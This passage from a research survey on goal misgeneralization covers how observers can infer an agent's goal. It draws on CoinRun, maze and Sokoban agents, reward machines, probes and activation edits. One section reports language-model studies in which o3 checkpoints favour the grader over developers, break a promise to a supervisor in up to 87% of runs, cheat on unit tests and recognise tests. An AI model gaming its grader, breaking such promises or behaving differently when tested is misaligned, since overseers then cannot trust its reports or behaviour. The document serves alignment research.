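Shape usually mattered more than color, and features from the first round of training kept some of their value after the second. But networks don't always favor shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal's color, 89% of the time.

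Brown and Young also built a simple model of how the value of each feature changes during training. It has 57 parameters, which are the same for all 298 agents in a larger data set. When they fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two rounds better than the alternatives they tried. A model like this could give an observer a reason to expect "end" rather than "coin" before any test. But Brown and Young built their mazes out of colors and shapes, so they knew which features to put in the model. With camera images from a real office, someone would first have to find the features.

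### Pleasing the grader or the user

Language models raise the same question, but it is harder to see. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want gives the same answers as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the CoinRun agent to introduce this problem.

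They separate the two by changing what the model believes. They train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which describe a grader that prefers one coding style and developers who prefer the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the preferences reversed. For a style f, such as using double quotes, the measure is

gap = rate of f (grader wants f, developers don't) − rate of f (developers want f, grader doesn't).

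A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Users or a fictional EU law can take the developers' place.

The documents have to describe both sides. In earlier trials they described only one, and the results were ambiguous. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The model's own reasoning had made the two preferences coincide again.

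The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew from early to late stages, while the gaps between users, developers and EU law changed little.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. They measured how often the model broke its promise at an early and a late stage of training.

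| Belief about the grader and OpenAI's leadership | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The method mostly worked in tests with known answers. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. In three other tests, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader. A version that others had trained to cheat on unit tests favored the grader more strongly, with an average gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for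 the original.

The evidence for growth during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. Still, it suggests that "what the developers want" can describe a model's behavior well in many situations without being what the model follows.

The simple remedy that worked in CoinRun is also unavailable here. Moving the coin reduces the reward of an agent that heads for the end of the level, so further training can correct it. But a model that correctly predicts the grader gets a high reward in every training task, however varied the tasks are. If the grader makes mistakes, the model gets more reward by following the grader than by doing what the developers intended.

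### When the reward came from the same labels

An agent doesn't have to learn the observer's propositions, even when its reward depends on them. In CoinRun, only touching the coin earned a reward, yet the agent did not have to learn "coin". Training favors whatever behavior earns rewards in the training levels, so the agent could rely on any distinction that matched "coin" in those levels.

The objection is partly right about agents that receive the reward machine's state as an input. Such an agent uses the labels to track its progress, so the observer's propositions do describe its memory of the task. But its navigation may still depend on something else, such as fixed coordinates. Suppose an agent always trained with the coffee machine at (3, 6), and someone then moves the coffee machine. In u₀ (no coffee yet), the agent walks to (3, 6), where the label is now {}. The reward machine correctly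 stays in u₀, so the agent may remain at that square indefinitely.

The objection is much stronger if the items change places in every episode, as they did in Pannacci and colleagues' work. The observer's labels are then a good guess at the agent's propositions, at least for layouts of the same kind, although other features may still coincide with the labels.

### Adding more propositions

A larger vocabulary helps because it can reveal that several goals fit the data equally well when one had seemed certain, as adding "end" to "coin" did. It doesn't show which goal is correct, though, and the number of possible goals grows fast. If k propositions are always true together and never separately, 2ᵏ − 2 combinations never occur. A machine can reward or ignore each of these, so 2^(2ᵏ − 2) machines with a single state fit the data, which is 4 machines for two propositions, 64 for three and 16,384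 for four.

The right proposition may still be missing. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through to the other side. "End reached" would therefore also have been the wrong proposition, though closer than "coin".

The network that estimates future rewards, which the agent uses only in training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. Two parts of the same system had learned different substitutes for the coin, so even a complete vocabulary might not contain a single proposition that describes both.

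For language models, Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their list of parties is incomplete. A model might, for example, follow OpenAI's published rules for model behavior more closely than any party on the list. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warns that focusing on reward would miss other motivations that are close to it and at least as plausible.

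In a small, closed environment, the observer's list of propositions can be complete. On a grid with 16 squares, every proposition about the agent's position corresponds to one of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets of squares, and an observer could consider them all. Langosco and colleagues similarly treated every accessible square in a larger grid as a possible goal. Their calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that kept going to the goal's old location was goal-directed. They note that in large, complex environments it is hard to define a useful set of goals and the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

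### Separating the candidates by experiment

Moving the coin shows whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, and the permeable wall shows whether it stops at the end. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent's behavior is optimal for two rewards that would lead to different behavior elsewhere. More data from the same environment can't separate such rewards, so an observer has to see the agent in a different one. An observer who can choose the agent's histories, as in the active queries described earlier, can look for the most informative test.

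Once the possible goals are explicit, choosing between them may take very little further information. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm that compared the rewarded training images with unlabeled images from 50 levels with moved coins. It produced two possible rewards, one for the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could then choose between them by picking one of two example images. An agent with the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of levels, while an agent that pursued the average of both rewards got it in 65.42%. But the algorithm could distinguish the two rewards only because the unlabeled images included some where the coin was not at the end of the level.

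An observer who knows the intended reward can also find out that an agent's goal is wrong without guessing what that goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary that looks for levels with the highest regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese isn't in its usual corner, so the adversary chooses more of these levels for training. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the original levels, every version of this method produced agents that went for the cheese.

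The method worked less well in a maze where the agent had to collect keys to open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was the right strategy, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests. The most flexible adversary had to estimate regret from experience, so it did worse here than ordinary training unless it was given the exact maximum reward for each level. All versions also assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels. High regret shows that the agent isn't pursuing the intended goal effectively, but not which goal it is pursuing instead.

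Language models can also recognize a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model's answer looked loyal to users, but the model had reasoned that graders would reward siding with users. Partly for this reason, the researchers change the model's beliefs through training instead, though they are unsure whether that will work on more capable models, which might notice the change.

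Experiments work best when the observer controls the environment and can list the plausible goals, and when the agent can't recognize the test. CoinRun meets all three conditions, but each experiment there distinguishes only the goals that lead to different behavior in the levels the observer chose.

### When equal behavior is enough

When "coin" and "end" predict the same behavior, some purposes don't require knowing which one the agent is pursuing. If two propositions coincide in every state the agent could reach, either will do for prediction. For example, the manager of a building where nobody will ever move the coffee machine can use a reward machine over "coffee" and "office" to predict the robot's route, even if the robot is heading for (3, 6). The observer's labels are also adequate for someone who only wants to know what the reward was for.

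But people usually ask about an agent's goal because they want to know what it will do in circumstances they haven't observed, and equal behavior so far is not enough to predict that. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who had seen only those runs could reasonably have concluded that the model cared about keeping promises, and would not have expected it to break its promise in 87% of runs when it believed the opposite.

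## Taking the propositions from inside the agent

An observer who can inspect the agent's network has more evidence than behavior alone. The network computes actions in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. If some activations track the coin and others track the end of the level, the observer could read the labels from them instead of choosing a labeling function in advance.

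The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A linear probe has a weight vector wₖ for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score wₖ · g, where g is the vector of activations. With one probe per proposition, every step gets a label and every episode yields a trace that JIRP or a similar method could take as input.

### Decodable, used and pursued

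An accurate probe shows only that a property can be decoded. The agent may not use the property, or may use it as part of its beliefs about the environment rather than its goal. Suppose the coffee robot's network encodes the color of the carpet, the positions of the vases and the position of the coffee machine. Probes could be equally accurate for all three, even though the carpet's color has no effect on what the robot does, the vases affect its route, and the coffee machine determines where it goes.

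Some decodable structure doesn't come from training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences generated by a process with four hidden states. It then sorted the activations into four clusters and estimated how likely each cluster was to follow each of the others. When the sequences revealed the hidden states clearly, the estimates came close to the true transition probabilities, with an error of 0.114 against 0.379 for shuffled clusters. But an untrained network's error was only 0.120. Training made a clear difference only when the hidden states were harder to infer from the sequences, where the error was 0.221 with training and 0.271 without.

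To test whether an agent uses a property, researchers edit the activations and check whether the behavior changes as expected. Such an edit can have no effect even at a point where the property is easy to read. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square on a grid described in text. A probe with one hidden layer found between 83% and 99% of the goal squares, though it also marked neighboring squares as goals. The probe read the activations at the formatting markers that end the prompt, at a single layer. Replacing those activations with ones from a grid with a different goal square did not change the agent's actions. The edit worked only when it was made across all layers at once and at other positions in the text.

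The result can also differ between training runs. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks to steer a hidden finite-state machine into an accepting state. The agent saw the symbols but not the machine state, and chose only about half of the symbols. On one task, a linear probe could decode the machine state well. Allchin then edited the activations to represent a different machine state. In three of five training runs, this changed the action to the one appropriate for the new state in up to 47% of cases, more often than a random edit of the same size did. In the other two, it worked no better than the random edit. Someone relying on the probe alone would have concluded that all five agents used the machine state.

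Editing an agent's representation of a property can change its behavior even if the property isn't part of its goal. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) identified features that encode which cells of a maze connect, and perturbing them changed the network's behavior predictably. The network uses these features, but they describe the maze rather than the goal. One way to distinguish the two kinds of feature is to check whether an edit changes the agent's route or its destination.

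Decoded beliefs can also keep an observer from misjudging the agent's goal. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed the language model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Without the decoded map, an observer might have taken these moves as evidence of a different goal.

### A finite-state machine from a recurrent policy

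Probes need a list of properties to look for. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, instead extract the symbols from the agent's own network. A recurrent policy computes features fₜ from each image and combines them with its memory hₜ. Both are continuous vectors, so the policy could be in a different state at every step.

Koul and colleagues trained two small networks, one to compress the features and one to compress the memory. Each learns to reconstruct its input after passing it through a bottleneck whose units take only the values −1, 0 and 1. They inserted both networks into the trained policy and, where the score dropped, trained the combined network to match the original policy's action probabilities.

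In practice, the modified policy has finitely many memory states and observation symbols. Running it produces a table of which memory state follows each combination of state and symbol. A standard procedure then merges states that behave identically and symbols that always have the same effect. The result is a Moore machine, a finite-state machine that outputs an action in each state.

For the video game Pong, merging reduced one version of the machine from 373 states and 372 symbols to 3 states and 10 symbols, with the same perfect score. Each symbol led to the same state whatever the current state was, so the policy used no memory. In Bowling, by contrast, the machine had a single symbol, so the policy ignored the screen and played a fixed sequence of actions, which would not have been obvious from watching the agent play.

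The symbols are a labeling function in the sense used here, because each observation maps to one of finitely many symbols. The merging step also removes distinctions that don't affect the recorded actions, whereas a vocabulary chosen by an observer may keep them. But the machine outputs actions instead of rewards. It describes how the agent plays Pong, and an observer would still need inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's goal.

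The symbols also have no names, and neither do the groups of squares in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. Koul and colleagues left the meaning of the Atari symbols to future work. An observer of the coffee robot could find the symbol that moves the state machine from "before coffee" to "after coffee", then show the network an image with the coffee machine in another place. If the symbol still appeared at (3, 6), it would stand for the square rather than the coffee machine.

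That check depends on how well the bottlenecks handle unfamiliar images. In Breakout, the best extracted machine scored 423 points, compared with 773 for the original policy. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to rare situations that the bottlenecks reconstructed badly. For example, the agent has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the extracted machine never pressed it. Rare situations are also the most likely to separate "coin" from "end", so the extraction is least reliable in the cases an observer most needs to check.

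### Cheese-tracking activations in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

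Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from a different maze and checked the agent's choice at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The most likely action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behavior mainly, though not exclusively, through the position of the cheese.

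Setting a single activation to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The agent changed its destination, which is better evidence of a goal than a change of route. Mini and colleagues measured the effect as the geometric mean of the agent's probability of taking each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, this average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square produced a higher average than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

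The same network also shows why one proposition may not be enough. Using three distances, such as the one from the dividing square to the cheese, Mini and colleagues predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close by. "At the cheese" and "in the corner" therefore both describe part of the goal, and a reward machine would need a further proposition, such as "near the cheese", to specify when each applies.

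The cheese channels indicate where the cheese is, but the proposition "at the cheese" is true only when the agent gets there. To get a labeling function for a reward machine from these channels, an observer would have to compare the position marked in them with the agent's own.

### The plans of a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that had not been given a model of the game. They suspected that it still planned ahead, and they chose two concepts its plans might use. For each square, the first concept is the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept can take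 one of five values: the four directions and "never".

The network stores 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers, so a linear probe that reads one square and predicts one of five values needs only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the plans. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent used the time to search.

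Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either kind of route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

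| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random edit | Box takes the long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent uses these concepts. But in every successful case it still put all the boxes on the targets, so the edit changed its plan but not its goal. The concepts also differ from the propositions in a reward machine, because whether the agent will push a box left depends on its future behavior and not just on the board. An observer can still use a decoded plan to see where the agent is heading.

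### No method yet from activations to an inferred goal

The obvious next step is to read a trace from the agent's activations and pass it to one of the algorithms that infer reward machines or LTL formulas. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that does this to find a trained agent's goal, though several methods come close.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) produces something very like a trace. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which learns without labels to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. At every step, the method records which named features are on. The names include facts about the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and upcoming decisions, such as "gripper closing next". If the robot closes its gripper too early, the record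 can show that the decision feature was on while the feature for "gripper near bowl" was off. However, the method passes the record to a linear classifier that raises an alarm when the robot is about to fail, and doesn't look for the order of events the robot is trying to bring about.

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) infers a finite-state machine from learned symbols, using an extended version of L\*. But the symbols come from an encoder trained on recorded demonstrations, not from the demonstrator's network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extracts logical rules from whether individual neurons are on or off, but the rules describe a single pass through the network and can't express that one event comes before another. X's clusters have transitions between them, but the networks only predicted sequences, and there was no goal in them to find.

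The record of Ahmed and colleagues could technically be given to a SAT solver. The features would sometimes fire at the wrong moment, so the solver would have to tolerate errors. The method would also need the agent's memory to depend on the task in a regular way. Allchin's results are fairly encouraging about this. Of 106 hidden machines whose state the probe could not recover well, only two had agents that earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. Agents that do well therefore usually encode the machine state, at least in these small tasks.

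### The observer's concepts return

A supervised probe needs labeled examples, so the observer still has to choose the property and supply the labels. In the original CoinRun levels, a probe for "coin" and a probe for "end" would have the same training data, so they would be the same probe. Looking inside the network doesn't distinguish the two properties if the data come from the same levels.

Unsupervised features avoid this at first, but someone has to say what they mean. Ahmed and colleagues do this with a fixed rule. Let F be the set of activation vectors on which a feature fires and X the set on which a concept from their list is true. The rule computes

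precision = |F ∩ X| / |F| and recall = |F ∩ X| / |X|,

discards concepts that score below a minimum on either, and picks the one with the highest recall. A name must then pass the same test on new episodes. This is stricter than asking a person to look at examples, but "coin" and "end" would have the same precision and recall in every ordinary level, including new ones. And if neither is on the list, the feature gets another name or none.

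The name given to a feature can also be slightly wrong. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found features that seemed to mark the targets but were sometimes one square off. A person looking at a picture of the board will still recognize the pattern, but a program that read the feature as "target here" would sometimes label the wrong square.

The most serious difficulty is that a feature may behave differently in new states. Ahmed and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues, in an earlier study of robot policies, classed at most one feature in ten as general. The others fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues found many more general features by analyzing each part of the input separately, so the share depends partly on the method. Even so, a feature that matched "bowl grasped" in every recording could fail to fire in a different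 kitchen.

Unlike a list of squares, an internal feature has a value for any image, so an observer can test how it responds to a seventeenth square, or to a coin in midair, without waiting for the agent to go there. But the feature's response isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. The cheese channels tracked the cheese even in parts of the maze where it had never been during training, yet the agent often ignored cheese that was far from the corner. Labels from these channels would have marked the cheese's location correctly but misidentified the agent's goal.

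### A test for "coin"

The maze study suggests how to test whether "coin" is the CoinRun agent's own proposition. The observer first needs a feature that tracks the coin separately from the end of the level. The feature must follow the coin when the coin moves and the end wall stays, and must not change when only the wall moves. Still images are enough for this step because the agent doesn't have to act.

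The observer then takes a level with the coin in its usual place and replaces only the feature's activations, using those from the same level with the coin on a side platform. The platform is far enough from the route to the end that the agent can't pass it by accident. If the agent is pursuing the coin, it must leave its route and go to the empty platform. As a control, activations from another level with the coin in its usual place should make little difference.

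Copying activations from real levels is safer than setting them by hand. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edits push a network into states it never reaches on its own, where its behavior may reveal little about how it normally works.

One remaining alternative explanation is that the agent is heading for the end of the level and uses the coin to tell where the end is. Such an agent would also go to the platform, mistaking it for the end. Repeating the edit with the end wall in view, or editing a feature that tracks the wall, should separate the two explanations.

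| Edit | Agent pursues the coin | Agent pursues the end and ignores the coin | Agent pursues the end and uses the coin as a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin feature marks the platform, wall out of view | Goes to the platform | Goes to the end | Goes to the platform |
| Coin feature marks the platform, wall in view | Goes to the platform | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Wall feature marks a nearer place, coin and wall in view | Goes to the coin | Stops at the nearer place | Stops at the nearer place |

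Only the pattern in the second column supports "coin". Real results would be less clear-cut, since even the cheese channels changed the agent's choice in just 40% of mazes. An agent might also pursue the coin when it is close and the end otherwise, so the result would vary with the distance to the platform.

If neither edit has any effect, the agent may simply be moving right, which would fit its running on through the permeable wall. The observer may also have missed part of the network that responds to the coin, as Mini and colleagues missed part of the network that responds to the cheese. Moving the real coin to the platform would distinguish these cases, because only an agent with an undiscovered coin feature would go and get it.
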